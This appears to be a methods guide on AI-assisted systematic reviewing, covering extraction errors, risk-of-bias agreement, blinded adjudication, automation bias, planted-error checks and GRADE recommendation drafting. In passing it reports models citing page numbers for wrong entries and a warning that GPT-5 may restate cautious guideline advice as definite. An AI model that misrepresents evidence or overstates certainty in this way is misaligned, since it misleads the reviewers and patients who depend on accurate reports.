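
| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrects it | Swapped treatment arms for the main outcome |
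| Moderate | May affect how someone interprets the data, but does not lead to a wrong conclusion | A mean age of 54 instead of 45, in a review that does not analyse age |
| Inconsequential | Most likely affects nothing | 40.5% entered as 40.48% |

An accuracy figure counts all three equally. In the 2025 study, the AI-assisted arm was two percentage points more accurate overall, but its advantage on major errors was only 0.2 points. Cochrane therefore sets a separate limit on major errors when deciding whether to keep testing an AI tool.

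An error's grade depends on which data it affects. In an earlier test on ten trials, Claude's output revealed 21 minor errors in data that people had extracted. One person had entered the standard deviation of patients' disease duration as 1.1 instead of 11.1. This had little effect because disease duration was a background characteristic. In the main outcome, the same missing digit could have decided the result of the meta-analysis.

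### A standard error in the wrong column

Suppose that pain scores fall by an average of 4 points among 100 patients, with a standard deviation (SD) of 10. The SD describes how much the patients differ from each other. The standard error (SE) describes how precisely the trial measured the average:

SE = SD / √n = 10 / √100 = 1

The paper gives the result as "4.0 ± 1.0", and the second number is labeled in a footnote as the standard error (SE). The AI enters it as the standard deviation. With a sample size of 100, the statistical software then calculates an SE of 1/√100, or 0.1. A trial's weight is 1/SE² when τ² is zero, so the mistake raises this trial's weight from 1 to 100.

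Four other trials each found a fall of 1 point, with a standard error of 1.

| | Trial's share of the total weight | Pooled fall in pain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---|
| Correct entry | 20% | 1.6 points (0.7 to 2.5) |
| SE entered as SD | 96% | 3.9 points (3.7 to 4.1) |

The wrong result is more than twice as large and also looks much more precise. The distortion is smaller if the trials' true effects vary. With τ² fixed at 1, the trial's weight only about doubles. When trials use different pain scales, the mistake also inflates the trial's own effect, because reviewers divide each difference between groups by its standard deviation. A 4-point difference becomes 4 standard deviations instead of 0.4.

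A checker who looks only at the quotation will find "4.0 ± 1.0" and approve the entry. The checker has to read the whole table, including the footnote that shows whether 1.0 is a standard deviation or a standard error. Ordinary software can flag any standard deviation that is far smaller than the others on the same scale. If multiplying it by √n gives a value close to the others, it is probably a standard error.

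### A checking plan for 1,800 items

In the 2025 study, 2.5% of items still contained major errors after one person had checked the AI's draft. A review of 60 trials with 30 items each has 1,800 items, so at that rate 45 would contain major errors, and the team needs a second check to reduce that number. If the second checkers catch 80% of the errors, they correct 36 and leave nine. If those nine are scattered at random, they would affect about eight of the 60 trials.

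At two minutes per item, checking everything again would take 60 hours. A team without that time should concentrate on the items that can change a conclusion and those that AI tends to get wrong. Outcome data often belong to both groups. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, accuracy was 83.7% for treatment details but 71.6% for outcomes. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) likewise recommends matching the degree of automation to the complexity and risk of each type of data.

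| Items | Per trial | In 60 trials | Second check |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Critical outcomes: events or means, SDs and numbers analysed in each arm | 8 | 480 | All |
| Time point, patients analysed, unit and direction of the scale for those outcomes | 4 | 240 | All |
| Other outcomes | 6 | 360 | Only values that look out of line |
| Patients' characteristics at the start | 7 | 420 | Only those used in a subgroup analysis |
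| Country, design, funder and registration | 5 | 300 | None |

The first two rows contain 720 items, which take 24 hours to check. If those rows contain 36 of the 45 major errors, a second check that catches 80% of the errors it covers would leave about seven there and nine in the other rows, or about 16 in all. If the team instead spent the 24 hours on 720 items chosen at random, it would encounter only 18 major errors, catch about 14 of them, and leave about 31 in the review.

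The second checker should extract these items from the paper without seeing the draft, to avoid automation bias. The ChatGPT-4o study found more false answers when the paper did not contain the requested item, but models also write "not reported" when the figure is there. For critical outcomes, the checker should therefore search the full paper and its supplements before accepting "not reported".

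Some tools mark their own answers as low or medium confidence. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* reports that these flags typically covered no more than 10% of items and caught most of the errors, but it does not report how many errors they missed. A team can use such flags to add items to the second check, but not to remove critical outcomes from it.

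Running the extraction twice is another way to flag possible errors. When Gartlehner's team repeated its ten-trial test four weeks later, the error rate was similar, but all but one of the errors were in different items. The two runs agreed on 93.4% of items, a rate that would leave a team with 1,800 items about 119 differences to check. The test was small and used an old model, so the number could be quite different today.

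Errors also help the team decide what to check next. If the second check finds two standard errors entered as standard deviations, the team should recheck that column for all 60 trials, because the same instruction produced every entry.

### Risk of bias: when experts disagree

Reviewers can usually find in a paper the number that belongs in a table, but they often can't determine from it whether a flaw in the trial matters. With RoB 2, reviewers answer factual and interpretive questions in five areas, and their answers lead to a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Two experts can agree that 12% of patients dropped out and still disagree about whether this distorted the result.

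Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each rate 80% of trials as low risk and 20% as high risk, and they agree on 70% of the trials. Chance alone would produce 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% agreement, so κ is only (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

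In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) compared a human panel's ratings of 50 trials with those of OpenAI's o3 and those in the published reviews. For the panel's ratings, three people assessed each trial with RoB 2 and then reached a consensus. The researchers measured agreement with a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

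| Overall rating | Same rating | κ (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---|
| Panel members with each other | 70% | 0.56 |
| Review authors with the panel | 54% | 0.36 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| AI with the panel | 46% | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| AI with the review authors | 36% | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.30) |

The AI agreed with the panel less often than the review authors did, but the intervals overlap widely. In three of the five separate areas, its κ with the panel was higher than theirs. The AI and the review authors differed more clearly in how they disagreed with the panel. The panel rated 11 trials as high risk, and the AI and the review authors each identified five of them. But the AI gave that rating to 12 of the other 39 trials, while the review authors gave it to only one. Part of the reason may be that the AI was prompted to judge strictly on reported information, while the panel also consulted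 trial registries.

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested four models against published ratings. Agreement (κ) ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on 100 trials rated with Cochrane's older tool, RoB 1, and from 0.06 to 0.13 on another 100 rated with RoB 2. The models were not very consistent either. When the researchers repeated the RoB 2 assessments, each model's κ with its own earlier ratings was between 0.34 and 0.52.

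People can do just as badly as models with RoB 2. Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, cites a κ of 0.16 for experienced reviewers' overall ratings and 0.04 to 0.45 for individual domains. Nyrhi and colleagues consider their models' low scores consistent with such figures.

That comparison is too generous to the models. If experts score 0.16 with each other and random ratings would score about 0, a test on 100 trials can barely distinguish an expert from a random guesser. When experts agree this little, a low AI score proves neither that the AI is wrong nor that it is as good as an expert. Even high agreement would not be conclusive, because people and models can share a mistaken idea of what causes bias. To find out which ratings are right, researchers would have to examine the reasons behind each one or test whether the ratings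 predict distorted results.

Readers also have to check that two studies, or two figures in one study, use the same statistic. Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, tried a simpler tool called ROBUST-RCT on nine trials. Agreement among three people was 0.49, and agreement between four models and the human consensus ranged from 0.46 to 0.69. The human figure is a kappa, but the AI figures use Gwet's AC2, which often gives higher values, so the models' apparent advantage may come from the choice of statistic. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, the panel members' agreement on the same ratings was 0.56 by kappa and 0.71 by AC2.

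These tests used models from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer models may follow RoB 2 better. A review team can improve agreement among its human reviewers now by writing down how it will apply RoB 2, for example how much dropout it will accept for each outcome. Vidor and colleagues cite a study in which agreement among reviewers rose from −0.15 to 0.42 after they adopted such instructions.

The AI can then collect facts such as how the trial concealed treatment assignments and how many patients left each arm. A person can check these like any other extracted data. The team should give the AI the protocol and registry entry, because Nyrhi and colleagues' models failed to retrieve public protocols even after finding the registration numbers. Two people should judge the risk of bias independently before they see the AI's rating, then reread the passages behind any concern that only the AI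 raised. In Gandhi and colleagues' sample, that would have meant going back to 12 trials that only the AI had rated as high risk. The study did not measure time, so nobody knows whether this would take less work than a third human reviewer.

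## Resolving disagreements and keeping human review effective

A disagreement between a reviewer and an AI shows the team where to look again. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), researchers found human errors that could have made them miss relevant studies if the models had not flagged the records. When the reviewer and the AI agree, nobody looks again, and their agreement means little if the reviewer just accepted the AI's answer. The team therefore has to record the reviewer's judgement before the reviewer sees that answer.

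### The adjudication procedure

1. The reviewer records a decision, a one-line reason and, for full texts, the page. The software locks the entry and hides the AI's answer until then.
2. The software compares the two answers using a rule the team set in advance. For example, 40.5% and 40.48% might count as a match.
3. A coordinator classifies each disagreement as a slip, a clinical question, a methods question, a question that needs both kinds of expertise, or an unclear rule.
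4. The coordinator sends it to the expert whom the protocol names for that class. The expert receives the paper and the two answers, labelled A and B in random order, without knowing which came from the AI.
5. The expert chooses A, B, neither or "the paper does not say", and writes down the reason. Only then does the coordinator reveal the sources and add the result to a running tally.

Removing the labels may not be enough to hide which answer came from a model. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, a psychiatrist classified mismatches between clinicians and models with the model labels masked, but also read the models' written rationales. A long, fluent explanation can reveal its source, so the coordinator should shorten both answers and put them in the same format. The study's independent check of the psychiatrist's classifications is also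 worth copying. It covered 150 mismatches and agreed well with the psychiatrist on which were ambiguous and which were definite errors (κ = 0.82).

A completed record for an invented trial might read:

> Two answers conflicted at full-text review of record 412. Answer A was to exclude it because all participants had diabetes, and answer B was to include it because all participants had obesity. The disagreement was classed as an unclear rule. The lead author and the endocrinologist named in the protocol adjudicated and chose B, because the protocol requires obesity and does not mention diabetes. The criterion was reworded, and 37 earlier exclusions were rechecked. The adjudicators were told only after the decision that A came from the AI and B from the reviewer.

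The recheck matters because an unclear rule will have affected other records too. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, adjudicators corrected roughly a third of the "data sharing" labels they audited, mostly because annotators had understood the term differently. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites "adequate" follow-up as a phrase that reviewers interpret differently. The team should reword an unclear rule without looking at the results of the affected studies, and log the change as a protocol amendment.

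The published review should include the tally. Under *PRISMA-LLM* (2026), a proposed reporting checklist, authors would report their adjudication procedures, disagreements, corrections and audit outcomes. Khalil also wants them to state who made each judgement.

### Content experts and methodologists

| Disagreement | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One answer takes the placebo column for the drug column | A trained reviewer who gave neither answer |
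| Clinical meaning | Whether two pain scales measure the same thing | Content expert |
| Method | Whether a trial analysed everyone it randomised | Methodologist |
| Clinical meaning and method | Whether dropout distorted the pain scores | Both, separately at first |
| Unclear rule | Whether a trial that enrolled people from age 16 counts as a trial of adults | Lead author with the relevant expert |

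Resolving a disagreement about risk of bias often requires both a methodologist and a pain specialist. The methodologist knows how missing data can distort an average, and the pain specialist can tell whether the patients who left the study were probably those in the most pain.

In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's risk-of-bias ratings with a human consensus on 128 studies of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The two gave the same rating, or ratings in the same direction, for about 92% of judgements. A PFAS expert re-examined 85 disagreements, siding with the human consensus on 40 and with the AI on 26, and choosing a rating in between for 19. An adjudicator who had to choose one of the two original ratings would have got those 19 wrong. However, the expert knew which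 ratings came from the AI, so the expert's decisions may partly reflect an opinion of AI.

### When the human answer counts as correct by definition

Many evaluations use a human-made table as the reference standard, so when an AI corrects a human mistake, they count the correction as an AI error. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, for example, scored two tools against data that people had extracted for published reviews. If a reviewer entered 20 deaths where the original study reported 26, this scoring would mark 26 as wrong and 20 as correct.

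Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, used language models to find possible errors in human reviewers' answers. Two people classified 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials as testing a drug or something else, and a third settled their disagreements. Eight small language models did the same task. In 88 cases at least four models gave the same answer and it differed from the human one. A fourth reviewer changed the human answer in 38 of these cases. Measured against the corrected answers, the original human answers were therefore only 96.3% accurate, and a perfect model would have scored 96.3% against the originals. For extracting the number of patients, the fourth reviewer chose the models' answer in 18 of 45 cases.

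The fourth reviewer could read the models' justifications and may have found some of them too persuasive. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* has the same weakness. Two reviewers saw both the original decision and the AI's unanimous decision before they relabelled five of 98 included records as exclusions. This relabelling would have raised a model's sensitivity from 94.9% to 100% if those five were the only included records it had excluded.

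Blind re-judging avoids this problem and can change a score considerably. In the 2025 study within reviews, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction*, the AI-assisted and human-only tables matched on 77.2% of items, so the AI-assisted table would have scored 77.2% if the human-only table had been the answer key. It scored 91.0% against the blinded adjudicators' answers. Part of the 14-point rise comes from items where the tables differed but neither was wrong.

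Otto-SR's developers also used blinded adjudication to correct the original reviews' data before measuring accuracy. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports 93.1% extraction accuracy for the system and 79.7% for human researchers. Both scores use the corrected data, so they do not show how much adjudication changed the ranking.

Reviewing only the cases where a model and human annotators disagree misses the errors they share. In *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention*, the two disagreed on 15% of the test set. A domain expert found the humans wrong in 39% of those cases, the model in 55% and both in 6%. These corrections raise the model's accuracy from 85% to about 91%, but only if every label that the model and the annotators agreed on was right. An evaluator can test that assumption by having someone re-judge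 a random sample of the agreements.

### How people respond to wrong AI answers

There is little direct evidence of automation bias in systematic reviewing. In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019) report a randomised study of reviewers using RobotReviewer, an early program that suggests bias ratings, but they set out to measure time saved and usability.

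*When AI Meets Systematic Reviews* (Salehi-Pourmehr, Kabiri and Hajebrahimi, 2026) describes a case from practice in which a student used an AI tool to complete a review of 59 studies in about two days. The tables looked finished and professional, and the supervisor was impressed until she checked them. The extraction had missed information that was not clear from the abstracts, and the search matched the question so poorly that a librarian had to redo it.

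The most relevant large experiment involved annotation, which is similar to checking extracted data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the experiment's 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Experiments on medical diagnosis show larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

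| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and a review team would not knowingly use a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. The drop may therefore differ in size when reviewers check the output of a good extraction tool.

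Training does not remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was 14.0 percentage points lower than the other group's (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 28 points lower.

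The comparison group in that trial received correct advice, so some of the difference may be due to the loss of useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a study of 223 health professionals, provides stronger evidence on this point because it included a baseline. It reports that wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

### When both reviewers miss the same study

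With AI as second reviewer, the review loses a relevant study only if the AI and the person both exclude it. The chance of this is

share lost = share the AI misses × share of those that the person also misses

Suppose the AI misses 5% of relevant studies and a person working alone misses 13%. If their errors are independent, the review loses 0.05 × 0.13 = 0.65% of relevant studies. If the person instead sees the AI's answers and accepts 60% of its misses on sight, but judges the other 40% properly and misses 13% of those, the review loses 0.05 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.13), or 3.3%, which is about five times as many.

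The next table applies these rates to 200 relevant studies, assuming that the person also accepts 60% of the AI's correct inclusions on sight.

| | Person judges independently | Person accepts 60% on sight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both keep the study | 165.3 | 180.1 |
| Only the AI keeps it | 24.7 | 9.9 |
| Only the person keeps it | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Both exclude it, so the review loses it | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| Agreement | 83% | 93% |

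A manager who watched only the agreement rate would think that the second team was doing better.

Hiding the AI's answers prevents people from copying them, but it can't make the errors fully independent, because a vague abstract can mislead both a person and a model. If the AI misses 5% of the relevant studies and the person misses 40% of those, the review loses 2% of the relevant studies.

Models also share errors with each other. The eight models that Courvoisier and colleagues tested classified the trials with 87% accuracy on average. If three such models made independent errors, they would be wrong on about 0.3% of the abstracts on which all three agreed. The typical trio in the study was wrong on 1.8% of those abstracts.

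#### The two-threshold simulation

Nowak, Opalek and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Thresholds*, simulated a system in which one person screens records alongside a classifier. The classifier scores each record, then votes to include those above an upper threshold and exclude those below a lower one. It leaves records between the two thresholds for manual review. The researchers tuned the settings on 60 Cochrane reviews and tested them on another 100.

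| Simulated condition | Recall | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic human errors | 95% or more | None needed |
| More human errors on borderline records | Slightly lower | More conflicts between person and model |
| Model trained on random labels | 97.5% | 12.6% of records postponed, instead of 2% to 3% |
| Person's decisions closely follow the model's | Below 90% | None |

Even a useless model did little harm, because the system sent more records to people. In the last condition, the dangerous one, recall fell while conflicts and postponements stayed low, for the same reason that agreement rises in the 200-study example.

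The researchers work for Evidence Prime, a company that makes review software, and they deliberately used a weaker model that was not a language model. They also simulated the human reviewers, so the study does not show how often real reviewers follow a model this closely. Its results still show that a low conflict rate is evidence of good screening only if the team has separate evidence that the reviewer works independently.

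### What the safeguards can do

#### Hidden answers

Wherever a person screens every record, the software should by default hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has decided. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to commit to an answer first. The software must also hide less obvious signals, such as a record's place in the AI's ranking, which may influence whether a reviewer includes it. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* lists this rank-order bias as a concern. A team that screens a ranked list can shuffle each batch before reviewers open it.

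A checker has to see an AI draft to correct it, so the check is not independent of the draft. For critical outcomes, a second reviewer therefore extracts the data without seeing the draft, which provides an independent answer. Errors planted in the rest of the draft measure how well people check it.

#### Planted errors and catch rates

The coordinator copies the AI's draft and replaces some correct values with errors the tool is known to make, such as swapped treatment arms, standard errors entered as standard deviations, and omissions. The checkers know that the coordinator plants errors but not where. The coordinator keeps a list of the changes and restores every original value before the analysis.

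A reviewer's catch rate is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. Suppose a reviewer finds 18 of 30 planted errors, or 60%, and also corrects 24 real ones. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the table contained about 24/0.60 = 40 real errors, and about 16 remain. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 42% to 75%, so plausibly 8 to 33 real errors remain. This estimate is too imprecise to rank individual reviewers, but it is enough to show that the table needs another check.

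Without planted errors, the number of corrections is hard to interpret. A checker who changes almost nothing may have received a draft with few errors or may not be reading it. The coordinator should also count the correct values that checkers change to wrong ones, because people who expect planted errors may see mistakes that aren't there.

For screening, the equivalent is to mix known relevant records into the records being screened. Relevant records that the AI has wrongly excluded before are the most informative, because the number of relevant records lost depends on how many of the AI's misses the reviewer also misses.

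A second AI can safely replace the human checker only if it passes the same test. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a trial in which a language model reviewed a human-made table containing planted errors. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four irrelevant passages. It missed all 40 cells affected by swapped columns and rows, and cited page numbers in support of the wrong entries. A newer model may do much better, but the team needs to measure its performance.

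#### Warnings and workload

Some tools mark answers that deserve more scrutiny. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 72 physicians and six cases, three with wrong recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light may also turn green when the rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

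AI explanations are a less reliable safeguard. *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A quotation with a link to the right table is therefore more useful to a checker than a paragraph defending the answer.

The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is only indirect. People in the annotation experiment corrected less when corrections took effort, which suggests that tired or hurried reviewers will also correct less, but none of these experiments varied how long people worked. A team can set its own limit by comparing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch early and late in a session. If they catch 80% in the first hour and 50% in the third, they should stop after two hours.

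### Whether the safeguards cancel the time saved

In screening, these checks take little of the time that AI saves. In the earlier example of 5,000 abstracts, using AI as the second reviewer saves about 83 hours compared with using two people. Hiding the AI's answers from the human reviewer adds no human decisions, and mixing in 60 known relevant abstracts adds one hour.

The objection is stronger for extraction. The 2025 study found a saving of 41 minutes per trial report, which is about 41 hours over 60 trials. The safeguards could cost most of that:

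| Safeguard | Hours |
|---|---:|
| Second person extracts 720 critical items without seeing the draft | 24 |
| Experts settle 72 differences at five minutes each | 6 |
| Coordinator plants 30 errors at five minutes each | 2.5 |
| Total | 32.5 |

That leaves a saving of only 8.5 hours. But the human-only tables in the study had about the same rate of major errors, so a careful team would need the second extraction and adjudication there too. Using AI then adds only the 2.5 hours for planted errors, and the net saving is about 38 hours. A team that currently does without a second check can't count on that saving, because it would have to add the hours for second extraction and adjudication, which would improve its data as well as make its use of AI safer.

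Risk-of-bias assessment leaves the least time for added safeguards. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* reports a mean of 755 seconds per trial with RobotReviewer's suggestions and 824 without, so any safeguard that takes more than 69 seconds per trial cancels the time saving. The same review reports a much larger saving, from 5,340 seconds per study to 495, but in that comparison people assessed seven areas of bias and the software assessed only four. Newer models may save more time, but until a team has measured that, the better reason to use AI for this task is to find concerns that the human reviewers overlooked.

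## Certainty ratings, summaries and recommendations

Once reviewers have a pooled result, someone has to rate how certain it is, decide whether the benefit is worth the harm and the cost, and write a recommendation. AI can now draft all of this. A reviewer can check a drafted certainty rating against GRADE's written guidance, but trial results can't settle how much harm is acceptable in exchange for a benefit.

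### From a pooled result to a vote

After the certainty ratings, the panel works through GRADE's Evidence to Decision framework, a form that covers benefits, harms, patients' values, costs, fairness and feasibility. The panel then decides the recommendation's direction (for or against) and strength (strong or conditional). It tries to reach consensus and usually votes if it cannot.

| Step | What AI can draft | What people decide | Reason |
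|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing outcomes and thresholds | A list of outcomes and published thresholds | Which outcomes are critical, and how large an effect must be to matter | The answer depends on what patients care about |
| Rating certainty | A rating and reason for each GRADE domain | Disputed domains and the final rating | Indirectness and risk of bias need clinical and methodological judgement |
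| Comparing benefits and harms | Effects per 1,000 people | Whether the benefits outweigh the harms | People can accept the same figures and weigh them differently |
| Patients' values | A summary of surveys and interviews | How much weight to give them | A simulated patient does not live with the result |
| Cost and fairness | Budget calculations, studies of access | What the health system should give up, and for whom | The people affected need someone they can hold to account |
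| Recommendation | Alternative wordings | Direction, strength and every vote | Only a person can answer for a vote |

Suppose a drug prevents 10 heart attacks per 1,000 people but causes 20 extra gallbladder operations. If the panel considers a heart attack three times as bad as an operation, the benefit outweighs the harm (10 × 3 = 30 against 20). If the panel considers it only one and a half times as bad, the harm outweighs the benefit (10 × 1.5 = 15 against 20). AI can do this arithmetic for any weight, but the panel has to choose the weight and defend it.

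### Rating certainty

A certainty rating also depends on choices that reviewers make before they apply the rules. In the earlier pain example, the pooled fall was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.5. If the question is whether the treatment reduces pain at all, the whole interval is above zero, so imprecision is no reason to lower the rating. If patients only notice a fall of at least 1 point, the interval includes effects too small to matter, and the rating drops from high to moderate. An AI tool that sets this threshold has therefore made part of the panel's decision.

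*GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists this threshold among the things a reviewer must specify and check, along with the source of the baseline risk, the statistical model, the subgroups and the point at which high-risk studies dominate the evidence. Guyatt, one of GRADE's leading developers, is working on an AI rating tool and expects it to need "major human input" from someone who knows the method well.

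The GRADE Working Group is also building an official tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version based on decision rules. The project group drew these rules from official guidance, and GRADE experts validated them. The group plans to add generative AI later. It is still evaluating the rules and the interface and has not yet sought formal approval, so a panel should not treat a GRADErater rating as endorsed by the Working Group.

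An earlier rule-based program shows which domains are easy to automate. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) compared the program's ratings with human ones for 115 Cochrane reviews. The ratings agreed 63.2% of the time (κ = 0.44). The program was 97% accurate on imprecision, which it judged by the number of participants, but only 73% accurate on risk of bias. However, it used an adaptation of GRADE, and counting participants is much simpler than choosing a threshold and comparing a confidence interval with it.

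*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of language models. The researchers' system covers the process from question to draft recommendation. At most steps, two AI agents do the same task and software sends their disagreements to an expert. The researchers tested the system on 12 questions from eye-care guidelines by England's NICE, then repeated the test with a single GPT-4.1 agent and no expert.

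| Agreement with NICE | Full system with an expert | One AI agent alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final certainty rating | 86% | 69% |
| Risk of bias | 83% | 70% |
| Extracted data | 98% | 85% |
| Draft recommendation judged exactly consistent | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The second column lacks both the expert and the second agent, so the comparison can't show how much the expert contributed. The experts were senior eye specialists and may have remembered what NICE had decided. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and a current one may do better alone.

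Even with 86% agreement, a panel still needs to review the AI's ratings. In a summary with seven critical outcomes, about one rating would differ from NICE's. GRADE normally takes the lowest rating among the critical outcomes as the overall certainty, so that one difference can change the rating for the whole question. NICE's ratings are judgements too, and another panel might agree with the AI on some of the differences.

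The single agent often wrongly judged that a trial had properly hidden the next patient's treatment assignment because the paper contained the word "sealed". The experts looked for details of the procedure, found none and treated the omission as a possible source of bias. Two agents that made the same mistake would agree, so the software would not call an expert.

In the eye-care test, the full system's only remaining extraction errors were missing numbers, about 2% of the data. The software did not flag them because it checked only for mismatches. On 20 questions from four other specialties, missing data rose to 19%. If the missing number is the only result for a harm, the panel may never see a certainty rating for that harm.

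### Recommendations drafted by AI

Lin and colleagues' system produced draft recommendations that agreed with NICE's on 11 of the 12 eye-care questions (95% confidence interval 65% to 99%) and 18 of the 20 others. To rule out memorised answers, the team also used six questions from guidelines published after the model's training data ended. All six drafts pointed in the same direction as NICE's recommendations, but with so few questions the true agreement rate could be as low as about 61%.

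They then used the system to update a question from NICE's 2017 cataract guideline, on how to give patients both distance and near vision after surgery. The original recommendation was not to offer multifocal lenses. Two cataract specialists worked with the system, while a separate group did the update without it.

| | With GUIDE | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies | 27 | 25 |
| Total time | 192 minutes, 65 of them involving experts | 23 days |
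| Who deliberated | Two specialists and six AI agents | Eight-member committee |
| New recommendation | Consider multifocal and similar lenses | Consider multifocal lenses |
| Outside experts who agreed with it | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The specialists had to make important corrections to the system. Its first search returned 9,740 records before they limited it to randomised trials and systematic reviews. It also left resource use and costs off the list of outcomes. The 15 outside experts did not know where each recommendation came from, which makes their ratings more credible. But 15 people are too few to show that the two versions are equally good, and all of them were eye specialists. One of the six AI agents played a patient, but no real patient rated the result.

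Another comparison tested AI on weak evidence. Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026), in *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, gave GPT-5.1 a set of 52 papers on hernias that form around a surgical opening in the abdomen. They asked it nine questions from the European Hernia Society's 2017 guideline and report that its answers fully or almost fully agreed with the guideline on six. Their detailed table shows only five matches, one of them qualified, and four partial matches. Some agreement was likely because the model had the guideline in the same session, though it was told not to copy it.

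The differences arose mostly where the evidence was very weak. The society made no recommendation on watchful waiting or on keyhole versus open surgery, while GPT-5.1 made a weak recommendation on each. GPT-5.1 also recommended strongly against one use of collagen mesh because a long-term series had found many recurrences. GRADE discourages strong recommendations on weak evidence, though it allows exceptions, for example to prevent serious harm. A panel might have accepted the strong recommendation against the mesh, but it would have had to explain why.

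Most of these differences reflect how willing each side was to act on weak evidence. A panel can decide this in advance, for example by telling the model to write "no recommendation" when certainty is very low unless a named exception applies. The panel should also check later versions of the text. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* that a model may restate a cautious recommendation as definite advice.

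AI can also give a separate opinion for the panel to compare with its own. *The 2023 MANCTRA Acute Biliary Pancreatitis Care Bundle* used GRADE to rate its evidence and had ChatGPT independently rate the quality of evidence and the strength of each recommendation. A panel that does this should record its own ratings first, for the same reason that a screener should.

### Plain-language summaries

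Patient members of a panel, like many readers outside it, may rely on a review's plain-language summary. Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, tested whether people understand AI-assisted summaries as well as human-generated ones. They randomised 465 adults and analysed data from 453. Each participant read three summaries and answered ten questions on each.

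Devane and colleagues' 2025 protocol sets out the checks before anyone read the AI-assisted text:

1. Two experts independently assessed ChatGPT's draft against a checklist that included accuracy and completeness.
2. They asked the model for corrections, in up to three rounds.
3. An expert edited the result and checked the findings, limitations and uncertainties.
4. A member of the public reviewed it for clarity and usefulness.
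5. A second expert confirmed that it met the standards.

These checks found numerical errors, which the team corrected before the trial.

Readers of the AI-assisted summaries scored 88.9% on average, and readers of the human ones scored 89.0%, a difference of −0.03 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.0). The researchers had decided in advance to consider the AI-assisted summaries non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, if their readers scored no more than 10 points lower. The lower limit of the interval, −1.9, is well within this margin, so the AI-assisted summaries were non-inferior. The published abstract compares the upper limit of 2.0 with the margin, but the lower limit is the relevant one because a negative difference means that readers of the AI-assisted summaries scored lower.

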